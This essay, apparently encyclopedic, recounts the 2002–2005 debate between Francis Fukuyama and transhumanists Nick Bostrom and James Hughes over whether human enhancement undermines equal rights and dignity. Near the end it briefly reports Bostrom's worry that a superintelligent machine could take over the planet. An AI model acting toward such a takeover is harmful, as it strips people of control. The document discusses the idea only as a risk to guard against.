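# Fukuyama against the transhumanists: the dispute over human enhancement, 2002–2005

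## The dispute and the people in it

In its September/October 2004 issue, the American magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight writers which ideas, if embraced, would "pose the greatest threat to the welfare of humanity". The political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lifespan and their mental and physical capacities well beyond present human limits. His two-page essay became the best-known part of a dispute that had begun with his book *Our Posthuman Future* in 2002. The dispute was over whether human enhancement (raising a healthy person's capacities, as opposed to treating disease) would undermine the belief that all people have equal rights. Fukuyama thought it would, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes, both officers of the main transhumanist organization, disagreed.

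### Where "the most dangerous idea" came from

Most of the other seven answers came from the politics of the Iraq war years. Hobsbawm (2004), in *Spreading Democracy*, attacked the American assumption that other countries can and should be remade in America's image. The journalist Robert Wright chose the "war on evil", Samantha Power chose business as usual at the United Nations, and Fareed Zakaria chose hatred of America. Martha Nussbaum chose religious intolerance, and the economist Alice Rivlin chose "free money", meaning deficit spending. Only the physicist Paul Davies, who worried that belief in free will was being undermined, chose a subject as far from the news as Fukuyama's. The editors had allowed for such subjects, writing in their introduction, which Pielke (2004) reproduced in *Dangerous Ideas*, that they wanted an "early warning" and that some of the ideas were still "embryonic".

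The superlative comes from the magazine, which ran all eight essays under the heading "The World's Most Dangerous Ideas". In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) called the movement "a strange liberation movement" and described its seeming reasonableness as part of its danger, but he did not call it the most dangerous idea in the world or rank it against any other. The phrase is not part of the argument of his 2002 book either.

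The replies were largely responsible for reducing the plural heading to a single "most dangerous idea". Ronald Bailey's reply in Reason, *Transhumanism*, was subtitled "The Most Dangerous Idea?", and Bostrom (2004), also titled *Transhumanism*, had nearly the same subtitle. A year later, Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* attributed the quotation "the world's most dangerous idea" to Fukuyama. This is partly fair, since Fukuyama accepted the editors' question and gave transhumanism as his answer, but it makes him sound more excitable than he was. He thought society was unlikely to fall suddenly for the transhumanist worldview, and worried more that people would "nibble" at biotechnology's offerings without noticing the moral harm.

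### The transhumanists

Organized transhumanism was small and fairly new. Its first base was California, where the philosopher Max More and a fellow graduate student, T.O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The "extropians" were mostly free-market libertarians who looked on the state as a threat to their plans for self-transformation. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, reported a poll of their mailing list from early that year: 56 percent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists, more than 80 percent were men, and more than half were under thirty. (A poll of whoever answers on a mailing list is weak evidence about a movement, though in this case the mailing list more or less was the movement.)

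Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later moved to Oxford, founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British utilitarian David Pearce in early 1998, though Hughes gives the year as 1997. They wanted it to welcome transhumanists of any politics and to be academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. The Association's Transhumanist Declaration asserted a moral right to use technology to extend one's mental and physical capacities. It also warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technology might wipe out intelligent life, expressed concern for all sentient beings, including animals and artificial intellects, and disclaimed support for any political party. Hughes counted 1,500 "basic members" in 2002. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* reports about 3,000 members in more than a hundred countries in 2005, with volunteers doing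 all the work.

Hughes taught at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut. He became the Association's secretary after a meeting with Bostrom and the philosopher Mark Walker in 2001, and later its executive director. His politics were social democratic. He proposed a "democratic transhumanism" in which government would regulate new technologies for safety and ensure that everyone had access to them, rather than leaving both to the market. In 2002 he wrote that much of transhumanist politics was the product of "elitist, male, American libertarianism". He had also exposed a neo-Nazi site in a ring of linked transhumanist websites, and in early 2002 the Association voted to declare doctrines of racial supremacy incompatible with transhumanism.

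The two wings disagreed about who should pay for enhancement, which would matter to a critic worried about equality. In its list of frequently asked questions, the Association first hoped that prices would drop, then suggested that a society that found the resulting inequalities unacceptable could redistribute wealth and cover genetic enhancements through social security. The Extropy Institute was closer to what a reader of Fukuyama's essay might picture, with rich Californians paying to become something other than human. Bostrom and Hughes, who answered Fukuyama at greatest length, spoke for the Association.

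### The technologies

Both sides were writing mostly about medicine. Fukuyama listed mood-altering drugs, substances that build muscle or selectively erase memories, prenatal genetic screening and gene therapy, and he pointed to the drugs that doctors already prescribed to change children's behavior. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* has a similar list that also includes anti-aging medicine, cosmetic surgery, prosthetics and closer links between people and computers.

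Only some of this existed in 2004, which matters for judging the predictions on either side. Psychiatric drugs were in wide use. So was embryo screening, in which a clinic fertilizes several eggs outside the body, tests the embryos' genes and transfers a chosen one to the womb. Screening selects among a couple's embryos without changing their genes. Germline modification is a genetic change made in an embryo, egg or sperm, which the resulting person's descendants inherit. As a safe way of improving children, it was still a prospect. So was life extension in the sense the transhumanists cared about, which meant slowing or reversing aging itself.

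Almost all of these techniques count as enhancement only in some uses. The same drug is therapy when it restores a failing memory and enhancement when a healthy student takes it. Fukuyama made this point, and it explains why he paid attention to a movement of a few thousand people, some of whom planned to have themselves frozen after death. He wrote that transhumanism "of a sort" was implicit in much of the research agenda of ordinary biomedicine. His target was that agenda, and the transhumanists openly said where it might lead.

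The transhumanists also discussed more exotic technologies, including molecular machines, copying a mind into a computer, and superintelligent AI. Fukuyama discusses none of them in his essay, and *A History of Transhumanist Thought* states that transhumanism does not depend on whether they are feasible.

### Fukuyama and the President's Council

Fukuyama was already famous for *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), in which he argued that liberal democracy was the final form of human government. His book on biotechnology grew out of that thesis. According to *Toward a More Communitarian Future*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, Fukuyama looked back at his prediction after a decade and concluded that biotechnology was the greatest threat to liberalism, because it alone could remake the human nature that liberal democracy was meant to serve. The "posthuman" in his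 title refers to whatever follows once people have altered human nature. Bostrom uses the same word for a being whose capacities greatly exceed those of any present human, so the two men sometimes argue about different things.

Fukuyama was also a prominent neoconservative, though by the summer of 2004 he was at odds with his allies over the Iraq war. openDemocracy described the stir he caused among them by criticizing the reasoning behind the war in detail in one of their journals.

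Fukuyama's seat on the President's Council on Bioethics worried the transhumanists more than his fame did. President George W. Bush announced the Council on August 9, 2001, in a televised speech about federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, and chose as its chairman Leon Kass, a bioethicist well known for arguing that repugnance can carry moral wisdom. According to *Homo Biotechnicus*, an admiring retrospective in The Lamp, the Council's report on cloning recommended a permanent ban on cloning to produce children, a four-year national moratorium on cloning for medical research, and a federal review of embryo research, genetic screening of embryos and genetic modification of embryos, eggs and sperm. If the review had led to a law, it would have covered two of the technologies that transhumanists most wanted to keep available to parents.

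In 2003 the Council, which advised the president, published *Beyond Therapy*, a book-length report on enhancement. It examined embryo screening, sex selection, germline modification, psychiatric and performance-enhancing drugs, and the slowing of aging, and weighed each against an ideal of a full human life lived through its normal stages. These topics made up nearly the whole transhumanist program. Bostrom complained that the Council's prestige was serving "a limiting bioconservative agenda".

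The Council could only advise. Its members disagreed about the moral status of a cloned embryo, and on research cloning they got no further than the moratorium. The proposals in its cloning report concerned cloning and embryos, so a healthy adult who wanted a better memory had little to worry about from them. But in February 2004 Bush replaced two members who had dissented from the moratorium, and critics accused the Council of putting politics ahead of science. To the transhumanists, the Council must have seemed to be hardening its position. They had already begun to organize. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More, an artist and a leading extropian, announced a political action committee to defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence against their opponents. President Obama disbanded the Council in 2009, soon after Bush left office.

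### The order of events

- 2002: Fukuyama publishes *Our Posthuman Future*. By March Hughes is calling it an "anti-genetic engineering manifesto".
- 2003: The President's Council publishes *Beyond Therapy*.
- August–October 2004: Fukuyama's essay appears in the September/October issue of *Foreign Policy*. Reason publishes Bailey's reply on August 25, before the essay is available online, and Bostrom's follows on the website Betterhumans on October 19.
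- November 2004: Hughes publishes *Citizen Cyborg*, his book-length case for democratic transhumanism.
- June 2005: The journal *Bioethics* publishes Bostrom's "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity".

*Citizen Cyborg* came out about two months after the essay, too soon to be a serious response to it. Hughes had been arguing with the 2002 book and the Council. Bostrom's short reply answers the essay directly but refers readers to the *Bioethics* paper for a fuller argument. The quarrel's slogan came from the magazine feature, but most of the philosophy is in the longer works on either side of it.

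### Who was a "bioconservative"

Bioconservatism means opposition to using technology to alter human nature. Few of the people called bioconservatives chose the label. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) lists Kass, Fukuyama, the health lawyer George Annas, Wesley Smith, Jeremy Rifkin and the environmental writer Bill McKibben as bioconservatives, though Bostrom admits that a scale from them to the transhumanists is crude.

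It is uncertain who coined the term "bioconservative". Hughes was using it by March 2002, when he called Kass a "staunch bio-conservative" and, in the next sentence, called Fukuyama and Kass "bio-Luddites", apparently without intending any distinction. He and Bostrom did much to spread it. "Bioconservative" was the more polite word. Carrico (2004), in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, objected that "luddite" was often "gratuitously insulting", since most people who oppose one technology depend on others and are grateful for them. The milder label was still in use more than a decade later, when Roache and Savulescu (2016), in *Enhancing Conservatism*, divided the field into bioconservatives and permissive "bioliberals". They conceded that the bioliberals were often dismissive of the values their opponents appealed to.

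The people on this list are not usual allies in American politics. Kass chaired a Republican president's council. Rifkin had long campaigned against the biotech industry and its patents on living things, and he told Utne Reader's *Humanity* that transhumanism showed Enlightenment rationalism running amok. Annas, whom Reason described as left-leaning, wanted the law to treat heritable genetic modification as a crime against humanity. They had reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Religious conservatives were defending a God-given order. Environmentalists distrusted the manipulation of nature, opponents of globalization distrusted the companies that would sell the technology, and some feminists saw reproductive technology as another way for men to control women's bodies.

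Hughes (2002) made a theory of this in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, arguing that attitudes to biotechnology were becoming a third axis of politics, alongside the economic and cultural axes of the twentieth century. *Trans-Human Expressway*, a libertarian review of *Citizen Cyborg* in Reason, called the book "wrongheaded" but agreed that the main divide of the new century would run between transhumanists and bioconservatives. The theory should be read with some caution, because it makes an association of 3,000 volunteers one of the two poles of future politics, and Hughes was running that association. Libertarians and social democrats both joined the transhumanists, but cultural conservatives hardly ever did, as *A History of Transhumanist Thought* concedes. Hughes (2006) himself called the religious right the "backbone and anchor" of the bioconservative side.

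That description doesn't fit Fukuyama well. The *Michigan Law Review* notice called him a "fundamentalist secular humanist", and even within the Council his worry differed somewhat from that of Kass, the chairman. Kass, who acknowledged debts to the Christian writers C. S. Lewis and Paul Ramsey, feared that mastery over the body would take the meaning out of birth, sex, work and aging, while Fukuyama feared what people with unequal natures might do to one another.

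## The case against enhancement: Fukuyama and his allies

Fukuyama's worry about unequal natures concludes a long argument that begins with the collapse of communism. Socialist governments had abolished private property, weakened the family and asked people to be altruistic toward mankind in general. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) argued that this could not have worked, because evolution shaped human beings to favor their kin and a small circle of friends. People will deeply resist a government that makes them spend their Saturdays working for the "heroic Vietnamese people." He thought liberal democracy outlasted its rivals because it lets people look after their own families and property, and restrains natural inclinations without trying to abolish them.

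In Fukuyama's account, human nature had protected people from their governments. The utopians of the twentieth century had only labor camps, propaganda and re-education, and human nature survived all three. Drugs that act on the brain, and later genetic engineering, might change human nature itself. This would not require a dictator, since well-meaning parents and teachers were already giving the stimulant Ritalin to restless children. Fukuyama therefore found Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* more troubling than George Orwell's *1984*. In Huxley's novel, almost nobody minds that the state breeds people into castes and keeps them happy with a drug.

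### What he meant by human nature

Fukuyama defined human nature statistically, as the sum of the behavior and characteristics "typical of the human species, arising from genetic rather than environmental factors". "Typical" refers to the middle of a distribution, so a trait can be typical despite exceptions. Pouches are typical of kangaroos even though a few kangaroos are born without them. His main example was height, for which genes set a range and the environment determines where in that range a population falls. Better food had made the average European woman of 2000 taller than the average man of 1500, but men were still taller than women on average, and past a certain point extra food makes people fatter, not taller.

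This answers fairly well the objection that cultures differ too much for there to be a human nature. It helps less in deciding which typical traits matter. The political theorist Larry Arnhart had proposed a list of twenty natural desires, which Fukuyama declined to adopt. In Claremont Review of Books, Arnhart complained that Fukuyama was vague about the content of human nature while relying on every item on the list. Some typical behavior is also bad, and Fukuyama himself mentioned taking bribes. He needed a further step to derive rights from a description of how people typically behave.

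### From human nature to rights

Fukuyama wrote that rights can come from God, nature or human agreement. He chose nature because citizens of a liberal democracy do not agree about God, and because, if rights rest only on agreement, a critic has no answer to a society that follows its own procedures and permits slavery. In a lecture the year before, reported in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Biotechnology Revolution* (2001), he had argued that without a substantive understanding of what a human being is, "you cannot assign that creature rights".

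Many philosophers think that David Hume ruled out deriving values from human nature in the eighteenth century, when he observed that writers on morals move from what "is" to what "ought" to be without explaining how. Fukuyama replied, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, that human wants connect the two. In MacIntyre's example, a man who does not want to go to jail, and will go there if he stabs Smith, ought not to stab Smith. Fukuyama thought that values grow out of wants and emotions, and that when wants conflict, the deeper and more universal one takes priority. A slave's longing for freedom outranks another person's wish for a two-week vacation. Thomas Hobbes had likewise derived a right to life from the fear of violent death, which he thought was the strongest human passion.

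The stabbing example is too weak for Fukuyama's purpose because it gives the man only a prudent reason to leave Smith alone. That reason disappears if he is sure of getting away with it, whereas a right is supposed to protect Smith in either case. Fukuyama's argument therefore depends mostly on the ranking of wants, and natural wants include ugly ones. The anthropologist Robin Fox had pointed out that evolutionary theory could support a natural right to revenge. Fukuyama answered that murder occurs in every society, but so do rules against it, and that people who reason about their situation can see why violence must give way to more fundamental ends. He conceded that this reasoning might never produce agreement, but thought it could at least rule out tyranny.

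Fukuyama's stronger reply to his opponents is that philosophers who claim to do without human nature rely on it without saying so. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He assumed that they would avoid risk, and he called the tendency to return favors "a deep psychological fact". The bioethicist John Robertson defended a parent's right to modify a child's genes partly on the ground that reproduction is "an animal or species urge". Anyone who defends enhancement by appealing to what people most deeply want is also arguing from human nature, as Fukuyama does.

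### Factor X

Equal rights must rest on something everyone shares. Fukuyama called this Factor X, the essential quality that remains after one strips away a person's skin color, looks, class, sex, culture and even talents. A being with Factor X is owed a minimum of respect. He wrote that people may cook, eat or enslave a creature without it, but he cannot have meant this quite literally, since he also accepted that animals have a right not to suffer unduly.

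Christians explain Factor X by their belief that God made man in his own image. Immanuel Kant's answer was the capacity for moral choice, but this requires a will free from natural causes, an idea most scientists reject. Fukuyama wanted an account that unbelievers and scientists could accept. He considered reason, language, sociability, emotion and consciousness, and defined Factor X as "all of these qualities coming together in a human whole".

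Fukuyama thought none of these qualities exists in its human form without the others. Human reason depends on emotion, and moral choice needs pride, shame and sympathy as well as reason. Chimpanzees scheme and form alliances, but only human beings debate rules of justice, which requires both language and social life. The human and chimpanzee genomes overlap by more than 98 percent, but he thought the small remainder had made a large difference, just as a single degree turns water to ice. He agreed with Pope John Paul II that some kind of leap had occurred between ape and human, but left open whether God had caused it.

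This composite answer explains why Fukuyama opposed changes that look like improvements. If dignity rests on a combination of traits, damage to any of them may matter, so a drug that dulled the emotions could harm dignity even if it left reason intact. But the composite answer also makes Factor X hard to define. A reviewer in The Christian Century agreed that rights need a basis in human nature, but asked what had become of faith, hope and love. The podcaster Walker, in *Notes on 'Our Posthuman Future', by Francis Fukuyama*, asked whether Neanderthals would have had natural rights, since a package of human traits seems to belong to humans by definition.

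Fukuyama himself saw a more serious difficulty. People have reason, conscience and feeling in different amounts, which might seem to justify giving them unequal rights. He replied that nobody agrees on the exact list of qualities, that measuring them in individuals is very hard, and that the person doing the measuring usually has a stake in the result. These are good reasons to treat people as equals, and they would still apply if some people were enhanced.

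### Emotion, and why he doubted machines would have it

Fukuyama thought emotion was at least as important a part of the package as reason or moral choice, because human values come from desires, fears and aversions. He borrowed a thought experiment from the political theorist Robert McShea, in which two creatures on a desert island can both reason and talk. One has a lion's body and human emotions, and the other has a human body and a lion's emotions. Fukuyama expected most people to befriend the one with the lion's body. He also wrote that nobody would feel guilty about betraying a version of *Star Trek*'s Mr. Spock who truly had no feelings.

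The book briefly discusses artificial intelligence. The technologists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had predicted that sufficiently complex machines would become conscious. Fukuyama suspected that machines would come very close to human intelligence, but he found it "impossible to see how they will come to acquire human emotions". An engineer could build a robot that used heat sensors to pull its hand out of a fire, protecting itself without feeling pain. Its behavior might pass for a human being's even if it had no feelings. Nobody understood why feelings had evolved in people, let alone how to produce them in a machine.

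Fukuyama sometimes wrote as if this were more than a reason for doubt. He called it obvious that a machine able to hold a human conversation would have no awareness of what it was doing, although he allowed that biology might one day explain how consciousness arises. He acknowledged that if Moravec and Kurzweil were right, the idea of human dignity would be in trouble, because people would turn out to be complicated machines.

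Fukuyama's emphasis on emotion also explains why he worried about drugs before genetic engineering. He feared that medicine, under constant pressure to relieve suffering, would gradually narrow the range of human feeling. Without suffering and death, he wrote, there would be no compassion or courage. He expected drugs to do most of what people imagined genetic engineering would do, and to do it sooner.

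### Saddles and spurs

Shortly before his death in 1826, Thomas Jefferson wrote that most people are not born with saddles on their backs, and that no privileged minority is born "booted and spurred" to ride them. Fukuyama took this as a statement of fact on which democracy depends. In a talk also titled *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) used it to explain the history of American rights. Women and black Americans had no political rights in 1776 because people believed that they lacked the necessary intelligence or temperament, and they gained those rights as people came to see that this was false. However, if equality rests on an observed similarity between people, a technology that in effect let parents breed some children with saddles and others with spurs might remove that similarity, and the equality with it.

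A member of the audience objected that people are already born with very different abilities, yet equality before the law survives. Fukuyama answered that these differences do not divide people into identifiable groups. A rich man's son may well be a good-for-nothing, because the rich are subject to the same genetic lottery as everyone else. If parents could choose their children's genes, advantages could accumulate in one class. In the book he added that such children would be aristocrats who, unlike the old ones, really were superior, and that they might see their success as deserved and lose sympathy for the less fortunate.

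Fukuyama did not think a genetic caste system was inevitable. He expected voters to resist it, possibly with "guns and bombs", and thought a government might instead use the technology to improve the prospects of children at the bottom. But even the pessimistic version of his argument is incomplete, because he did not specify how much enhancement would put somebody outside the shared human nature. Factor X was supposed to make today's large differences in ability irrelevant to basic rights, and a child with a better memory would still have reason, language and the usual emotions.

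### The arguments of the 2004 essay

Fukuyama began his two-page article in *Foreign Policy* with an argument about rights. Equality might be transhumanism's "first victim", because liberal societies base equal rights on being human, and enhanced people might claim superior rights over those left behind. He also asked whether anyone could refuse to follow once some had moved ahead. This challenges the claim that enhancement would be a free choice, since a parent who dislikes the technology may still feel obliged to use it if the neighbors' children have it. People in the poorest countries would probably be unable to get it at all.

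Fukuyama also argued, without relying on any theory of rights, that human virtues are bound up with human faults. People who were never aggressive could not defend themselves, people without feelings of exclusivity would not be loyal, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Changing one trait would therefore change others, and "we will never be able to anticipate the ultimate outcome". In the book, he argued that evolution linked aggression to cooperation because human groups fought one another, and the fighting favored groups whose members worked together.

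"Never" is too strong, because researchers can study a drug's effects and doctors can stop prescribing it. The argument is stronger against germline modification. As Fukuyama told his audience, a side effect might appear only when the child was sixty and the parents were long dead.

He also thought the harm would arrive in small steps, each of them reasonable. Ritalin was his best example. Attention deficit disorder, as he described it, is the far end of a normal range of restlessness, and the drug plainly helps children at that extreme. In milder cases, patient parents and interesting lessons might work as well, but a pill is easier, so medicating ordinary childhood behavior could become common without anyone deciding that it should.

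Fukuyama saw in sex selection how private choices could add up to a public problem. In South Korea, where parents preferred sons, 122 boys were born for every 100 girls in the early 1990s. The government then began enforcing its existing laws, and the ratio moved back toward even. Fukuyama cited this as proof that regulation can work. It also suggests that a society can notice a harm that develops gradually, though a lopsided birth ratio is much easier to notice than a loss of human depth.

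### The case against very long lives

Fukuyama objected to life extension as "individually rational and desirable but socially disastrous". Companies and universities promote people partly by age, and somebody who lived to 150 might compete for a job with his own great-great-grandchildren. Fukuyama believed politics would suffer too, because most people form a view of the world by about thirty and keep it, so new ideas win when a generation dies. He pointed to Russia, where he said only people over sixty-five still voted Communist.

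Some of his evidence concerned the cost of supporting frail old people, whereas the transhumanists wanted to make old people fit to work. He cited forecasts that the median age in Italy would approach sixty by 2050, and that Japan would go from four workers per retired person to two within twenty-five years. He acknowledged that these changes followed from low birth rates and existing medicine. He also granted that people might retrain at fifty and start a second career. His point about fixed opinions is harder to answer, but he assumed that people's opinions would still become fixed at the usual age even if their bodies aged more slowly.

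### The remedy, and what reviewers made of it

Fukuyama wanted governments to regulate biotechnology. In the interview *Our Posthuman Future*, he suggested the slogan "Hands off human nature" to Cromartie and said that in practice it meant permitting therapy and restricting enhancement. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Posthuman Future?* quoted him as saying that the purpose of medicine is "to heal the sick, not to turn healthy people into gods".

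Fukuyama (2002), in *Gene Regime*, called for an outright ban on reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child. He argued that the child would be the twin of one parent and unrelated to the other, and that permitting cloning would make designer babies harder to oppose later. For most other techniques he preferred rules to bans. He thought scientists had policed themselves well in the past, but he did not trust American biotech companies, which were by then spending nearly $11 billion a year on research, to observe fine ethical distinctions. He wanted countries to write their own rules first and then harmonize them.

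Some thought that research would move abroad. Fukuyama replied that murders still happen, yet nobody concludes that murder should be legal. His model was the regulation of experiments on human beings. The United States had tightened its rules after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed 399 poor black men with syphilis for decades without telling them what they had. Governments enforce such rules even though they slow medical research.

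He also wanted a new American agency, because the Food and Drug Administration's mandate was too narrow and much of the research was privately funded. In 2002 he favored a ban on cloning embryos even for research, but said he could accept the British system, in which a special authority permits such work under strict control. Five years later, according to *Bailey on Fukuyama's 'eugenics'* (Dvorsky, 2007), he was promoting an American version of that authority, which would cover fertility treatment and sex selection and judge ethics as well as safety.

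Several reviewers found Fukuyama's account of the dangers more convincing than his proposed remedies. In *Toward a More Communitarian Future*, June Carbone called him compelling on the dangers but "less persuasive" on how a liberal democracy should govern them. Arnhart, a sympathetic reader, thought the proposed policies vague and wondered how a cloned child's lopsided relation to its parents differed from a stepchild's. In *Less Than Human* (2002), The American Spectator's reviewer complained that Fukuyama ignored the human suffering that regulation might cause.

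Fukuyama admitted that the line between therapy and enhancement is blurry, though regulators draw blurry lines all the time. A bigger problem is that a rule based on this line would permit some of the changes he feared. Treatments for cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's are therapy by any definition, and if they all succeeded, people would live much longer, which he called socially disastrous.

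### Three allies

Leon Kass's objection to enhancement would hold even if everyone received the same enhancements. He was disturbed that the people in *Brave New World* are content. In a passage that Fukuyama quotes, he wrote that they have lost their humanity and "would not care if they knew". Their satisfaction therefore proves nothing. Kass's 2003 essay "Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls" called for respect for the particular nature that human beings have been given. He saw that gratitude for nature's gifts in general was not enough, because nature also gives people smallpox and cancer. He argued that turning a man into a cockroach would degrade him, and that turning him into something more than a man might do so too. Kass therefore had to explain which parts of human nature deserve respect and which a doctor may remove, and there he relied heavily on moral intuition.

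Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002), in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, expected posthumans to regard ordinary people as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. They thought ordinary people would foresee this and might strike first, so they described species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction. Annas had argued in *The Man on the Moon, Immortality and Other Millennial Myths* that from the Crusades onward people had justified killing their enemies by labeling them subhuman. The three lawyers wanted a treaty against starting any pregnancy with a cloned or deliberately modified embryo, which would rule out even the genetic cures that Fukuyama would have allowed. Their history is sound, but both sides in it were human, so it shows that genocide does not require a genetic difference and that a shared human nature has given people little protection.

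The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas was concerned with the relation between a designed child and the person who designed it. In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in German in 2001, he argued that people can treat one another as equals only if each can see himself as the author of his own life. A grown child can dispute and reject what his parents taught him, but not the genes they chose for him. He can neither undo their decision nor make a similar one about them in turn. Nobody chooses his own genes, but Habermas thought it mattered whether another person had chosen them. He made an exception for preventing grave disease, since one can assume that the child would have agreed. His objection would apply even to a single designed child in a society where everyone's legal rights were secure, but not to an adult who takes a drug to improve his own memory.

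## The replies of Bostrom and Hughes

Bostrom's first reply, in October 2004, challenged Fukuyama rather than Kass or Habermas. It attacked his claim that enhancement would destroy the basis of equal rights. Bostrom thought this claim needed three premises: that there is a unique human essence, that only individuals who have it possess intrinsic value and deserve equal rights, and that the enhancements transhumanists want would remove it. He doubted all three, but thought he could refute the claim without disputing the first.

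On the first, he wrote only that the human gene pool is always changing and that research on animal behavior had shown how closely people resemble the other great apes. Neither point much weakens Fukuyama's statistical definition of human nature, since a distribution can shift and still have a middle.

Bostrom answered the second premise by imagining a visitor from outer space who, like human beings, is conscious and a moral agent. He argued that surely nobody would deny her moral status just because she lacks a human essence. He thought a person who has altered her own biology should be treated no worse than the visitor, and he compared excluding her to excluding people because of their sex or skin color. He added that liberal democracies hold only that people are equal under the law, not that they are equal in their capacities.

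The third premise puts Fukuyama in a dilemma. He could define the essence broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, which Bostrom considered the only defensible way to base moral status on an essence. But enhancement would not remove that capacity, because people with longer lives and better memories would still be moral agents. A narrower essence might not survive enhancement, but the example of the visitor from space shows that rights never depended on it.

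Fukuyama's composite Factor X is meant to fall between these two. Bostrom's list of harmless enhancements includes "more control over emotions", which is what Fukuyama feared most. But making Factor X a composite doesn't make the argument about rights work. If a drug left someone unable to feel jealousy, she would have lost part of Factor X, yet Fukuyama would hardly take away her vote. The loss might be serious for her without affecting her legal standing.

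Bostrom's reply shows that enhanced people would deserve equal rights. But Fukuyama had also asked what rights they would claim over everyone else, which is a question about how people would behave. Bostrom conceded a good deal on this point. He expected discrimination both against enhanced people and in their favor, and wanted enhancements to be as cheap and widely available as possible. He was less charitable about Fukuyama's joke that transhumanists were about the last group he would like to see live forever, which Bostrom took as a wish for their death.

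### Two fears

In his 2005 paper "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity", Bostrom distinguished two fears. One was that becoming posthuman would degrade the people who did it, and the other was that posthumans would endanger everyone else.

Bostrom took Kass as the main spokesman for the fear that becoming posthuman might itself be degrading. He answered that what nature gives us is sometimes harmful, which Kass had already admitted. His more damaging point was that human nature in particular is a source of murder, rape, torture and racism.

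Kass had predicted that technical mastery of human nature would inevitably produce the drugged contentment of *Brave New World*. Bostrom replied that Huxley's characters are not posthuman. They have ordinary bodies and lifespans, most are intellectually impaired by design, and the state conditions everyone except ten world controllers and some outcasts not to want to think independently. He called the novel a tragedy of technology used "to deliberately cripple moral and intellectual capacities", the reverse of what transhumanists propose. He thought the way to avoid such a world was to defend parents' reproductive freedom and morphological freedom, meaning the freedom to alter one's own body and mind with technology or to decline to. The coercive eugenics of the twentieth century, he argued, had shown the danger of letting governments take such freedoms away.

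This reading of the novel is right, but it only partly answers the people who cited the novel, because freedom from the state does not protect against the well-meaning parents and teachers Fukuyama had in mind. Bostrom recommended education, persuasion and cultural reform for people who use their freedom badly, arguing that some people's bad choices do not usually justify taking the choice away from everyone.

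The second fear came from Annas and his colleagues, who foresaw genocide between posthumans and ordinary people. Bostrom replied that one group might always decide that another is fit for slavery, but that modern societies have laws and police to stop people from acting on such beliefs. He argued that these work even though citizens already differ greatly in strength and intelligence. He also doubted that humanity would split into two species, and thought enhanced people would more likely form a continuum that overlapped with the unenhanced.

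As an example, he noted that the tallest ninety percent of the population could, in principle, join together and kill or enslave the shortest tenth. They don't, so a well-organized society can hold together even if it contains many groups that could destroy the rest.

Bostrom's height example is weaker than it looks. Height confers little power, and the tall would win only because they outnumber the short nine to one. People above the tenth percentile also don't think of themselves as a group with common interests. Where a majority does think of itself that way, because of race or religion, it has sometimes done what Bostrom describes. Fukuyama was worried about an identifiable class with real and inherited advantages, and tall people are not such a class. If anything, the example fits the opposite danger, that an unenhanced majority would turn on a few enhanced people. The point about a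 continuum is better, though it depends on enhancement reaching many people in varying degrees rather than a few people all at once.

Bostrom allowed for one case in which laws and police might not be enough, where somebody creates or becomes a being so capable that it could take over the planet alone or with a few others like it. He thought that superintelligent machines could raise this concern "perhaps in a few decades". Whoever made such a being would be obliged to ensure that it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic ones. He wrote that an AI programmer should have to make a strong case that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence would be safer than the alternative. This reverses the burden of proof, which the paper elsewhere places on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Bostrom called the scenario science fiction for the time being and asked readers to keep it separate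 from medicines that improve memory or health. Even so, the exception means that his confidence in liberal institutions depended on how large the gap in abilities became.

### Two senses of dignity

Bostrom complained that people sometimes invoke human dignity as a substitute for clear ideas, and he distinguished two meanings of the word. Dignity as moral status is an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. Dignity as a quality is worthiness or excellence, which some people have far more of than others; a cruel man has little of it but keeps his full moral status.

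The distinction between dignity as a quality and dignity as a status clarifies much of the dispute. Kass was talking about the quality when he wrote that mastery would turn man into a "contented cow", while Fukuyama was talking mainly about status. Bostrom thought posthumans could have both, and might even reach a higher moral excellence than any human has. Some might instead debase themselves, as some people do now.

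Bostrom thought Fukuyama was treating moral status as a fixed quantity, so that if posthumans gained some, then infants, disabled people or the unenhanced would have to lose some. He countered that Western societies had already extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who were not white, and that there seemed to be no reason why they could not also include posthumans, or some of the higher primates, without excluding anyone.

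Bostrom's examples are good evidence that recognition is not a fixed quantity. They are less reassuring about posthumans, because in each one a powerful group admitted people with less power than itself. The unenhanced would instead be admitting newcomers more capable than themselves, and might then depend on their goodwill. The history of the suffrage provides little evidence about that situation.

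Bostrom also argued that people have already changed themselves a great deal without losing dignity in either sense. They read, drive cars, file taxes and live, by his figure, three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene. A hunter-gatherer might think them posthuman. Fukuyama would not count most of these changes, because he defined human nature by its genetic part, and a hunter-gatherer's baby brought up in Oxford would presumably learn the same skills as other children there. Bostrom's answer was that what people are depends on their technology and society as well as their DNA. The two men disagree here about what human nature includes, so evidence of how much people have changed since the Pleistocene will not settle the dispute.

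### Children whose parents chose their genes

The German philosopher Hans Jonas had warned that genetic planning would put the living in bondage to the dead. Bostrom replied that later generations would have better technology than their ancestors and could arrange to be less healthy and less intelligent if for some reason they preferred it. That may be true of descendants in general, but it would not help a particular person who had already grown up and minded how she had turned out.

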